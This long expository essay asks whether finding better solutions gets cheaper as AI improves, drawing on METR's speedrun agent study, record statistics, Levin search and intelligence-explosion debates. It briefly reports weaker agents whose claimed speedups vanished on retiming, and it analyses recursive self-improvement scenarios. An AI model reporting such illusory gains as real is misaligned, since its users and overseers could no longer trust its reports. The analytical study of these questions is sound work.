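# Does Finding Better Solutions to Old Problems Get Cheaper as AI Systems Improve?

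## The question and how search cost is measured

Some problems have a fixed statement and a fixed way of scoring answers, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities or making a given program run as fast as possible. People work on such a problem for years, and the best known answer improves in steps. An AI system working on the same problem proposes candidates, which are complete solutions that can be tested and scored, and keeps the best. Search cost is everything this process uses, measured in time, money, computing or candidates tested. As AI systems become more capable, search cost might fall, or it might stay the same or rise because the easy improvements have gone. People disagree about which will happen partly because they use "cost" to mean several different quantities.

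The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a history of the contest in April. It lists 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In July, for *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) gave the code behind record 78 (85.56 seconds) to several language models working as agents, which write, run and revise code without human help. The weaker models, GPT-5 and Opus-4.1, produced no gain over the starting code when METR retimed their final versions, although they had seemed to speed it up. GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.8 made the code measurably faster. Each 1% of speed costs about $2,500 in human labour, but this estimate is very rough and rests largely on interviews with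 two prolific contributors.

How much cheaper did the search get between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5? That depends on what one is pricing:

- **Matching an old solution.** Contestants passed the ten-minute mark long ago. What would a model spend to get there from the original 45-minute code?
- **Reaching a better score chosen in advance.** A time of 84.70 seconds is 1% below record 78. The target stays put whatever other contestants do.
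- **Beating the current record.** Here the target is the best time on the day, and it moves whenever somebody succeeds. A 1% improvement meant 27 seconds at the start of the contest and less than one second by record 78.

These prices can move in opposite directions. A new model might reproduce a ten-minute run for a few dollars while the next record costs more than ever, so looking only at the ten-minute run would make search seem nearly free. The price of matching a past result can also mislead because the winning code is public, and a model that has seen it can copy it instead of searching. This is why METR wants an agent that knows nothing of solutions later than its starting point.

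### Reading costs off a score curve

In a July 2026 note on metrics of agent capability, METR describes each system by its score curve, s(x), which gives the score the system reaches when it spends x. The fixed-score cost is the inverse, s⁻¹(q), the least the system must spend to reach a chosen score q. The cost of matching an old solution and the cost of reaching a better score chosen in advance are both fixed-score costs, and they differ only in whether q is below or above the best score known so far. The next-record cost is the same inverse taken just above the current record, so it changes whenever the record does, even if the system stays the same.

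People who compare optimisation algorithms have long worked with such curves. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes how fast an algorithm reaches a given quality from what quality it reaches on a given budget. On a graph with search cost on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis, the first is a horizontal cut and the second a vertical one. *COCO* (2016), a guide to assessing the performance of optimisers, recommends the horizontal cut because its results can be interpreted as quantities. Needing ten times fewer tests is a clear reduction in search cost, whereas doubling a score may be a trivial improvement or an extraordinary one, depending on the scale.

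A stronger system can reach the same scores as a weaker one for less money, or it can reach scores the weaker one can't reach at any price. Suppose the weaker system gains 10 points each time spending grows tenfold, but never scores above 40. One successor might get the same scores at a tenth of the cost and also stop at 40. Another might cost the same up to 40 points but keep improving as spending grows.

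| Score to reach | Weaker system | Curve moved left tenfold | Higher ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $100 | $10 | $100 |
| 40 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 50 | out of reach | out of reach | $100,000 |

The system whose curve moved left reaches every score it can reach at a tenth of the previous cost, so that one ratio describes its whole improvement. No single ratio describes the system with the higher ceiling. It saves nothing on any score the weaker system could reach, and at a score of 50, which the weaker system can't reach, the ratio of the two costs is infinite. METR makes the same point about real models. If each generation only moved the curve left by a constant factor, cost at a fixed score would capture all of the progress, but there is some reason to think that most of the improvement in new models comes at high spending. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026),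 in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also attribute the gains between generations mainly to solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less to savings on tasks that earlier models could already solve.

Calling a problem "out of reach" is always an inference, because a tester sees only that a system failed within its budget. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability. Decades without progress don't prove that a better solution is out of reach either. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked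 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The best construction hardly changed for nearly 80 years, until OpenAI (2026) announced in May 2026 that one of its models had found a better one, using ideas already familiar to algebraic number theorists.

### Metrics that reduce the curve to a number

Most published results give a single number instead of a curve. METR's note divides the candidate single-number measures into those that use only the agent's curve and those that compare it with a human curve.

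| Metric | What it reports | Where it breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Agent alone* | | |
| Score at fixed expenditure | s(x) at one budget | The curve is still rising at that budget |
| Score at practical plateau | The score where more spending buys little | The curve has no plateau |
| Expenditure at fixed score | s⁻¹(q) | The agent never reaches q |
| Returns to expenditure | How much score a proportional rise in spending buys | The curve follows no regular pattern |
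| Expenditure-adjusted score | Score net of cost | Somebody must first put a value on score |
| *Compared with people* | | |
| Binary time horizon | Whether the agent beats the score a person reached in a set time | It ignores the size of the margin |
| Continuous time horizon | The human effort that would earn the agent's score | It needs the whole human curve |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent still matches a person with equal money | The agent wins at every budget |
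| Expenditure saving | The most money the agent saves over human labour | Hard to estimate from noisy data |
| Relative cost at fixed score | Human cost of q divided by agent cost of q | The answer can change with q |

The choice of measure matters because the same cost curve can produce very different figures. Imagine an agent on the speedrun that finds a 1% speedup for $500 and then nothing more, however long it runs. People would spend $2,500 to find the same speedup, so at that score the agent is five times cheaper and saves $2,000. Its expenditure horizon is $2,500, since a person with a larger budget does better. Its cost for a 2% speedup is infinite.

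METR's real agents had expenditure horizons between $0 and about $3,000. In an article on METR's new metric, the technology news site The Decoder compared this with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest. It also pointed out that METR had left out the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, so the figures describe systems that newer ones have already overtaken.

The x in s(x) should include the cost of experiments as well as the cost of running the models. In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the total cost.

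### Blind search as a baseline

A searcher with no insight draws candidates at random and keeps the best. Probability theory gives exact results for this case, which make a useful baseline for smarter search methods.

After n independent draws, each candidate is equally likely to be the best so far, so the latest one sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records is therefore the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which for large n is about ln n + 0.577, as Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017) explain in their review, *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*. The result holds for any continuous distribution of scores. *Approximately Optimal Spatial Design* (2020), which uses record theory to judge how good a nearly optimal design is, gives about 7 records for 1,000 draws. For a million draws the formula gives about 14, with slightly more than half expected in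 the first thousand.

The same symmetry gives the waiting times. Suppose the searcher has made n draws and plans m more. The old record survives if the best of all n + m candidates is among the first n, which has probability n/(n + m). This is one half when m equals n, so the median wait for the next record is another n draws. Someone who has spent $10,000 on blind search therefore has even odds of needing at least $10,000 more to improve the result at all. Krug's *Records in a changing world* shows that the average wait is infinite, because very long waits are common enough to make the average diverge. The size of each improvement, unlike the wait, depends on the distribution of scores.

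This arithmetic explains how noise can look like progress to a model. If an agent uses a slightly erratic clock to time 100 equally fast versions of a program, it should see about five record times, four of which look like improvements on the first version even though nothing has improved. METR's raw trajectories plotted the best time so far, which is a record sequence of this kind, so the final code needed to be timed again.

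Human contestants in the speedrun start from the last winning code and learn from one another, so each new candidate comes from a better distribution than the one before. This is very different from blind search, which would need on the order of 10^33 draws to produce an expected 77 records.

Even so, a steady rate of records does not prove that search is getting cheaper. Krug reviews two ways in which records can keep coming at a constant rate. In the first, the number of draws grows by a factor a each period, and the chance of a record in any period settles at (a − 1)/a, so doubling the draws each time gives a chance of one half. In the second, the number of draws stays the same and the distribution improves by a steady amount each period. Yang, a statistician who studied Olympic records, estimated that the pool of athletes grew by about 8% between Games, which implies a record in a given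 event at only about 7% of Games. The real rate was much higher, and later work turned to models in which the athletes themselves improve. When AI systems break records year after year, we likewise have to separate the effect of trying more candidates from the effect of generating better ones.

### Quality measured in bits

Record counts show how often solutions improve, but not how much search it takes to reach a particular score. Measuring that requires a scale of quality that works across problems. Yudkowsky (2008) proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power*. A solution's quality in bits is −log₂ of the fraction of all possible candidates that are at least as good, which is the number of times the whole space must be halved to reach that fraction. If a quarter of candidates are at least as good, the solution has 2 bits, and if 1/2^k of them are, it has k bits.

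On this scale, blind search needs 2^k draws on average to find a solution of k bits, so each additional bit doubles the average. At k = 20, the average is 1,048,576 draws. Half of all searches finish within about 727,000 draws, but more than a third are still running after 1,048,576.

Critics have raised several objections to the bit count as a measure of a system's ability. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) pointed out that because the count ignores effort, a system that tries every candidate in turn scores best. Yudkowsky proposes in the essay to divide by the resources used. The count also depends only on the ranking of the candidates. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes, in which the second-best should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

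The most important problem in measuring search cost is choosing the baseline. Random strings of characters almost never make a working program, whereas random small edits to a working program often do. A speedrun entry of 84.7 seconds therefore has an enormous number of bits when measured against random text, but far fewer when measured against small edits to record 78. Both figures are correct, but a number of bits means little without a stated random process. No such figure measures how much work the search takes for someone who exploits the problem's structure. For example, summits can be equally rare on a smooth hill and in a jagged mountain range, but walking uphill finds the summit quickly only on the hill.

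### Faster testing and better proposals

If each candidate costs c to propose and test, and succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the expected cost of a success is c/p. METR's note cites the same ratio as "cost-of-pass". A system can become cheaper by lowering c or raising p. Either change can produce the same drop in c/p on a single target, but their effects can differ greatly across targets.

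Suppose blind search makes one test per second, a second system tests ten times faster, and a third tests at the same speed as blind search but its proposals are 1,000 times more likely to succeed.

| Average time to succeed | 20-bit target | 30-bit target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind search | 12 days | 34 years |
| Tests ten times faster | 29 hours | 3.4 years |
| Proposals 1,000 times likelier to succeed | 17 minutes | 12 days, if the advantage holds |

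Testing candidates ten times faster moves the whole curve left by a factor of ten. On a fixed budget, the gain is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whether the target is easy or hard. The searcher looks at the same candidates in the same order but gets through them sooner.

The thousandfold advantage in proposals is worth about 10 bits, but it may not stay at a thousand as targets get harder. If the system has learned what good solutions have in common, its guidance might supply half of the bits at any level. It would then need about 2^10 tests for the 20-bit target and 2^15 (about nine hours) for the 30-bit one, and its lead over blind search would grow with the difficulty. If it has only learned to imitate solutions that people have already found, its proposals might never include a 30-bit solution. In that case p would be zero and the expected number of tests infinite, even though blind search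 would solve the problem in 34 years. Better proposals can therefore move the curve left, raise its ceiling or lower its ceiling, and a measurement at one target isn't enough to distinguish these effects.

Better proposals may also cost more to make. If a language model's proposals are 1,000 times more likely to succeed, but each one costs 1,000 times as much to produce and test, c/p has not changed. Paying more for better proposals looks more worthwhile when testing is the main expense, as it was in METR's runs, because a more expensive proposal then adds little to the total cost and each avoided test saves a substantial amount.

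Forecasters care about search cost because designing a better AI system is partly a search of the same kind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to mean how much further improvement an AI gets by applying its abilities to improving AI. He describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which gains grow only with the logarithm of the effort, much as blind search gains one bit per doubling, and an "intelligence explosion", in which each gain makes the next come faster. Researchers use growth models of AI progress to study which conditions lead to which. There are three competing views on search cost itself. The first is that it falls as systems become more capable, because they make better proposals and waste fewer tests. The second is that each improvement takes as much search as the last, or more, because whatever remains unsolved is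 harder. The third is that small gains come to need little search while large gains still need a lot.

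## The view that more capable systems search more cheaply

The best-known argument for this view comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would arrive before 2000.

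Good's argument is about which designs a better designer can reach, not how much computing it would need to reach them. A machine might be able to design a better successor but need a thousand years of computing to do it. Anyone who expects an explosion must therefore also claim that a more capable designer finds a given improvement with less search. Ray Solomonoff, one of the inventors of algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction, worked out one way this could happen.

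### Search ordered by probability

Solomonoff treated problem solving as a search through programs, such as a search for one that turns a given input into a given output. Before testing any programs, the machine gives each one a probability, p, of being the solution. Testing them one at a time, most probable first, could stall the search because some programs run for years and some never stop. Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* describes a way around this found by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. The machine starts with a small time limit, T, and runs each program for at most p × T. If none of them solves the problem, it doubles T and starts again. A program with probability 1/8 gets at most an eighth of T, and a program that never stops uses only its own share.

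If the solution takes time t to run, the search succeeds in the first round whose budget exceeds t/p. That budget is at most twice t/p, because the round before had half as much and was too short. All the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so the whole search takes less than 4t/p. Solomonoff gives 2t/p, which holds if a round's budget lands almost exactly on t/p. He had used t/p as a rough estimate of search time before he met Levin, according to Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, and he named it the "conceptual jump size". Levin's method is close to the best possible for a machine that knows nothing beyond the probabilities, so making the search much faster on the same hardware requires better probabilities or a solution that runs faster.

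Suppose a solution takes ten steps, each one of eight equally likely basic operations. Its probability is (1/8)^10, or 2^-30. If a test takes one second, the conceptual jump size is 2^30 seconds, about 34 years. Now suppose seven of those steps form a sequence that kept appearing in the solutions to earlier problems, and the machine has stored that sequence as a single operation. The solution then needs only four steps, the stored sequence and three others. If the stored sequence replaces a basic operation that no solution uses, there are still eight operations to choose from, so the probability rises to (1/8)^4, or 2^-12, and the search takes about 68 minutes.

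The machine's speed and the problem's difficulty haven't changed. The probabilities of all programs can't add up to more than one, so making one solution more likely must make others less likely. If the block is added to the eight existing operations, each choice has probability 1/9 instead of 1/8, and solutions that don't use the block become harder to find.

| Operations available | Solution that uses the block | Ten-step solution that doesn't |
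| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight basic operations | 34 years | 34 years |
| Block replaces an unused operation | 68 minutes | 34 years |
| Block added as a ninth operation | 109 minutes | 110 years |

Experience of this kind greatly reduces the computation needed to search for solutions to problems that resemble the ones already solved, but it can increase the computation needed for the rest. Solomonoff wanted his machine to learn the contexts in which each function is useful as well as the functions themselves. This would reduce the extra computation, because a machine that recognised a problem as unlike those it had solved could leave the block out.

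Solomonoff used data compression to estimate how much faster a search could become. A compressor that halves the length of a machine's past solutions has found regularities in them, and a search guided by the same regularities raises the probability of a similar solution from p to √p. In his example, each test takes a microsecond and the solution has probability 10^-16, so the search would take more than 300 years. With a compression ratio of two, the probability becomes 10^-8 and the search takes 100 seconds. He guessed that real programs would allow a ratio of more than two and perhaps as much as three, partly because a compressor had shrunk a file of LISP code more than sixfold, much of it by shortening long names. That result is evidence of how much existing programs have in common with each other, but the solution to an unsolved problem may have much less in common with them.

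The same idea offers an answer to the objection that search gives only logarithmic returns. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that search through raw possibilities does give logarithmic returns. The chess computer Deep Blue searched the tree of possible moves, and such programs need exponentially more computing to keep improving at a steady rate. Garry Kasparov, the champion it played, searched among regularities he had learned, and human players seem to improve roughly in proportion to the time they study.

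Nobody can calculate a conceptual jump size without already knowing a solution. Solomonoff meant it as a tool for trainers, who would choose a sequence of problems with small jumps between them. Even then it is only an upper bound, because the machine may find a faster solution than the trainer's. Grace Solomonoff includes a comment by Alex Solomonoff on the harder case, where the machine has to learn things nobody knows. It could run short searches on all the data it can find and build a training sequence from the occasional success, but this would be very slow. Someone trying to beat the record on an old problem faces the same difficulty, since p for the winning solution is unknown and may be tiny. The theory gives a good reason to expect more capable systems to need less search to reach a score that known techniques can reach, but it gives no estimate of how much search the next record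 will take.

### Systems that learn their own building blocks

Several researchers have built programs that work roughly as Solomonoff proposed. Solomonoff compares his design with OOPS, a system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that stored successful code and reused it on later tasks. OOPS first practised on simple tasks from a small formal language, which gave it code to reuse. It then learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks.

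*DreamCoder* (2020) introduced a system that learns both new operations and a guide to using them. In its waking phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. It then alternates between two "sleep" phases. In one, it extracts useful pieces from these programs and adds them to its programming language. In the other, it generates programs in that language and trains a neural network on them to predict which pieces the solution to a new task will need. The larger language makes solutions shorter, and the network counters the ninth-operation problem by favouring different pieces for different tasks. The system worked in eight domains, so the method is not specific to one kind of puzzle.

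Large language models learn from far more examples than DreamCoder did. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) treats them as learned probability distributions over programs and examines what happens to Levin's guarantees when a language model replaces the theory's idealised computer. Learning such a distribution had seemed impractical for decades. On this account, training compute is spent once to raise p, and test-time compute is spent on each problem to do whatever search remains. But generating a proposal with a language model takes much more compute than running a four-step program, which offsets some or all of the gain from a higher p.

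### Can the gains continue?

A stored block reduces the effort of solving one family of problems only once, but Good's intelligence explosion requires gains that continue as the systems improve. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the necessary assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

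His formal version uses a single ability, such as programming, so it does not need a general measure of intelligence. Let G(x) be system x's level of that ability, and let G′(x) be the highest level of it in any system x can create. The thesis holds if a system with 10% more G than another always has at least 10% more G′ as well. Suppose that people can build a system that programs 1.1 times as well as they do. If the thesis holds, that system can build one that programs at least 1.1 times as well as itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the newest system programs more than 100 times as well as people do.

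The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the gains not shrinking from one generation to the next. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, ability levels off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott later pressed a similar objection. Chalmers answered that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Better designers can also go straight to a promising region of possible designs instead of improving the current one step by step.

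The Turing example is weak evidence for proportionality, because Turing could draw on decades of others' work in logic. As Chalmers acknowledged, the thesis can also be true on one measure of intelligence and false on another, such as the logarithm of the first. It therefore needs a measure that people have some independent reason to care about.

Replying to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He said he had no conclusive argument that intelligence far beyond the human level is possible, though he would be surprised if it weren't. He also described a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in the audience suggested at a talk in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers.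 The superteacher's pupils would teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect this, probably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because human brains limit how far the process could go. A defender of Good's argument has to show that designing AI systems is different from teaching in this respect.

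Even if the thesis is true, search may not take fewer resources as systems improve. G′ is the best system that x can create, with no limit on the resources x uses, so the thesis is about the ceiling of a score curve. Chalmers gets the speed of the explosion from a separate premise, that later systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains.

### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky looked for evidence of how much search each gain in intelligence requires in natural selection, the only search known to have produced human intelligence. Natural selection acts on random changes and can't plan ahead, and it worked in much the same way throughout the evolution of mammals. If each gain had needed ten times as much search as the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But Yudkowsky puts the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo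 erectus* at 3.2 million years and the next step, to *Homo sapiens*, at only 1.8 million.

These species are arbitrary markers, as Yudkowsky recognises, and nobody has a scale for measuring how much intelligence increased between them. He relies on brain size, tools and campfires, which he thinks show steady or slightly accelerating progress. He also points out that if intelligence had become much harder to improve, other species should have had time to nearly catch up, yet no other species is close.

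A more difficult objection is that a million years late in hominid evolution may have contained more search than a million years early on, because selection on intelligence probably became stronger as hominids came to compete more through their brains. Yudkowsky accepts this but uses population genetics to limit how much it can explain. A mutation that increases reproductive success by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the spread takes about 8,750 generations. If later improvements to the brain had been worth very little, most of them would have disappeared.

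However, the formula measures reproductive success, not intelligence. A tiny gain in intelligence might have brought a large reproductive advantage, for example if everyone preferred the cleverest available mate. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility but thinks that only a contrived reading of the record would show diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky's argument counts against the claim that every gain in intelligence takes many times more selection than the last. It gives much weaker support to the claim that each gain takes less, since his reading of the record is compatible with a constant amount of selection per gain. Evolution also differs from work on an old problem with a fixed score, because what counted as success changed with the competition. Yudkowsky expects engineers to face an easier task than natural selection did, because they can hold a whole design in mind and plan towards it.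 Evolution, which needs every intermediate form to be useful, has very rarely produced a freely rotating wheel.

### Reinvested gains, and two systems that stopped

An AI system that works on AI design would get better at searching for improvements as it improved, whereas natural selection did not get better at searching as brains improved. Yudkowsky argues that this difference changes the shape of the curve of progress over time. If a searcher of constant ability makes improvements at a constant rate m, total progress after time t is mt, a straight line. If the rate is proportional to the ability y reached so far, then dy/dt = my, and ability grows as e^(mt), like money earning compound interest. Solomonoff had already published a model of faster computers speeding up their own development in 1985.

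The same idea can be put in terms of discrete improvements, each of which makes possible a further improvement k times its size. Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. When k is below one, the gains shrink every round and total 1/(1 − k) times the first gain. When k is above one, they grow until something else runs out. In the first nuclear reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

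Optimising compilers are a long-standing example of programs that improve programs. They translate source code into machine code that does the same job faster. If programmers write one in the language it compiles and run it on its own source code, they get a faster compiler. If they then run the faster compiler on the same source code, they get the same machine code again, so the improvement stops after one round. Yudkowsky argues that this happens because a compiler must preserve what a program does. The faster compiler makes the same optimisations as the original in less time, but it is no better at finding new ones.

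He also considers a more favourable case, a compiler that normally runs out of time before trying every available optimisation. A compiler that is 20% faster can try 20% more of them. If the benefits grow in proportion, the speedup rises from 20% to 24%, then 24.8%, and approaches 25%. Here k is 0.2 and the total gain is 1.25 times the first gain.

EURISKO is a harder case for the view, because it could change its own search methods. Douglas Lenat built it in the 1980s out of heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding good ideas. Some of these heuristics proposed new heuristics, and EURISKO could apply them to any heuristic, including themselves. For instance, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It designed circuits, as well as space fleets for the war game Traveller, where it became champion without having played a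 human before. But its self-improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones. Lenat helped by removing bad heuristics by hand, and in the end he could not get it to improve any further.

According to Yudkowsky, EURISKO lacked insight, by which he means the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its changes to itself were either blind or the product of simple rules, so its chance of finding the next useful change stayed low. This explanation fits Solomonoff's theory well, but no result could count against it if we judge whether a system had insight only by whether it stalled. It would become testable if someone measured, before a system stalled, how often its proposed changes to itself succeeded and whether that rate was rising.

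Yudkowsky also expected a self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to grow very fast, with only a narrow range between. One commenter objected that his equation, dy/dt = my, doesn't imply this. The constant m can have any value, and a small enough m makes compound growth arbitrarily slow. Without an estimate of m, the equation is consistent with an explosion that takes a week or one that takes a century.

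### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008, doubted that general insight is so central to progress. In his view, progress comes mostly from many small improvements. Whenever people learn to change something new, they gain more ways to improve everything else, so he saw farming, writing and office software as no less "recursive" than a change to a mind's architecture. Yet the rate of growth has changed very rarely. Hanson saw no reason to expect one self-improving system to outpace a whole economy that has been improving itself for centuries.

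Yudkowsky suggested that an office computer makes its user perhaps 10% better at the work that leads to better computers, which is too little for the gains to sustain themselves. Hanson found 10% implausibly low. Yudkowsky replied that computers obviously help much more with tasks such as difficult integrals, but that only improvements that lead to further improvements count towards k. Neither of them had measured how much of the help computers give is of that kind.

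Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's reliance on an underlying curve of difficulty that nobody can observe. He thought that forecasters should show that new theoretical concepts work on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky answered that the observable trends came from researchers whose brains stayed the same, so there is little reason to expect those trends to hold once the researchers improve.

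Solomonoff's arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, because a higher p can come from either source. In the worked example, a single stored block cut the search time from 34 years to 68 minutes for one family of problems but didn't speed up the others. A system could collect thousands of such blocks, one domain at a time, and solve most known problems with less search, as Hanson describes. Yudkowsky's explosion requires a more general improvement, one that also raises the chance of finding the next improvement.

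## The view that each improvement costs as much as the last, or more

A system can get better at finding improvements and still make no faster progress, if the remaining improvements get harder to find at the same rate. Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view, but he wrote an argument for it, as the case for the "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that on most interesting tasks in computer science, computing power has to grow exponentially for performance to grow linearly, because the space of possible solutions is exponentially large and the easy solutions are found early. An AI that does an amount of work w on improving itself therefore gains only log(w). If it uses that gain to improve itself again, it gets log(w + log(w)), and further rounds add almost nothing.

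If w is 1,000,000 and logarithms are to base 10, the first round gives an improvement of 6. The second gives log(1,000,006), or about 6.0000026, and the third gives about a trillionth more than the second. In Yudkowsky's accompanying scenario, engineers can build AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one, so they aren't worth their cost. Faster chips also achieve so little that Intel has no reason to build new factories.

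The sequence converges this quickly because the formula adds the gain to the work, so an improvement of 6 adds only six units of work to a million. If an improvement of 6 instead made the machine six times as effective, the second round would have the equivalent of 6,000,000 units of work and give 6.78, and later rounds would approach 6.83. Reinvestment would then raise the total by 14% instead of almost nothing, but growth would still stop. With a fixed budget, this happens however one counts the gain, as long as the returns really are logarithmic.

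### Equal gains from each doubling

*The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes, as a general rule, that each doubling of resources brings the same increase in capability. Its author once added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga 500, and many years later added 2,048 megabytes to a Dell PC. The second upgrade was about 4,000 times larger but about as useful, because each doubled the machine's memory. A chess program gains roughly the same number of Elo points, a measure of playing strength based on game results, each time its computing power doubles. A programmer can do noticeably more in two days than in one, but 366 days are not noticeably better than 365. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and each design needs twice as much computing as the last to finish in the same time.

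Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Over five or six million years our ancestors' brains only tripled in size, but the result was language, science and control of the planet. The author thinks this happened because apes already had excellent perception, movement and social reasoning, and lacked only the ability to think in symbols. When a system is well developed except for one gap, a small change that fills the gap can bring an enormous gain. The author expects no repeat in AI because researchers have been working on every promising ability at once. The rule about doublings doesn't establish that AI has developed that evenly.

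A larger problem with the rule is that it describes what one method gains from more computing, and a better method can change how much each doubling adds. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the strongest Go programs relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some played no better on faster computers. Then programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by playing out many simulated games, and each doubling of computing power began to add a roughly constant amount of strength. A commenter on the essay gave the example of RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers had published as a factoring challenge. The classic estimate was that factoring it would take about 10^15 years, but a team did it in 1994 with a much faster algorithm.

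In a 2018 blog series for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar pace. Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess. If a machine of intelligence I improves the next design at a rate proportional to log(I), intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line.

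For example, a process that runs for a million units of time instead of a thousand reaches about 2,000 times the intelligence, compared with 1,000 times under steady progress. The more intelligent machine makes improvements less than twice as fast. Under Felten's assumption, each extra unit of intelligence therefore takes slightly less time than the last, but each doubling takes much longer. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of intelligence takes about 137 units of time, and going from one million to two million takes about 70,000.

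Felten found it very plausible that machine design resembles chess, but he did not claim to know it. He regarded this as a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems need. He concluded that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to explain why machine design should be different.

### Fishing out the pond

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives a more general reason to expect rising costs. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. For example, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so artificial researchers would also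 make most of the easy discoveries early and be left with harder ones.

He concedes that this may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. But even a slow rise in cost compounds over many rounds. If each improvement costs 10% more than the one before, the fiftieth costs about 107 times as much as the first. Bottlenecks add to the problem. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.

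Thorstad also uses this argument against Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Thorstad regards the example of Turing as a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easiest improvements. Critics of the intelligence explosion can accept that gains were proportionate then and still expect them to shrink later.

Thorstad is right that a better researcher doesn't change which discoveries are left. But how long a discovery takes depends on the researcher as well as the problem. An expert may need an hour to solve a problem that would take a beginner a week. The next discovery therefore takes longer only if the problems become harder more quickly than researchers improve.

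### How the cost can stay constant while the searcher improves

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, makes this comparison exact with an economic model. He built it to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In the model, researchers draw possible production techniques at random from a probability distribution. As the best technique found so far improves, each new draw is less likely to beat it.

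In a simple version, the share of proposals with a quality above q is q^−θ, where q is at least 1 and θ is a positive number that sets how quickly proposals become rarer as quality rises. Beating q then takes q^θ draws on average. If θ is 3, beating a quality of 10 takes an average of 1,000 draws, and beating 20 takes 8,000.

If the searcher has a capability c that multiplies the quality of every proposal, a proposal beats q when its original quality is above q/c. The average number of proposals needed to beat q then becomes (q/c)^θ.

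| Capability (c) | Quality to beat (q) | Average draws when θ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 125 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 8,000 |

Doubling the searcher's capability cuts the cost of reaching the old target to an eighth. If the record has also doubled, the next record costs the same as the last one did. If the record has quadrupled, the next one costs eight times as much. People who expect old scores to become cheap to reach and people who expect new records to stay expensive can therefore both be right about the same system.

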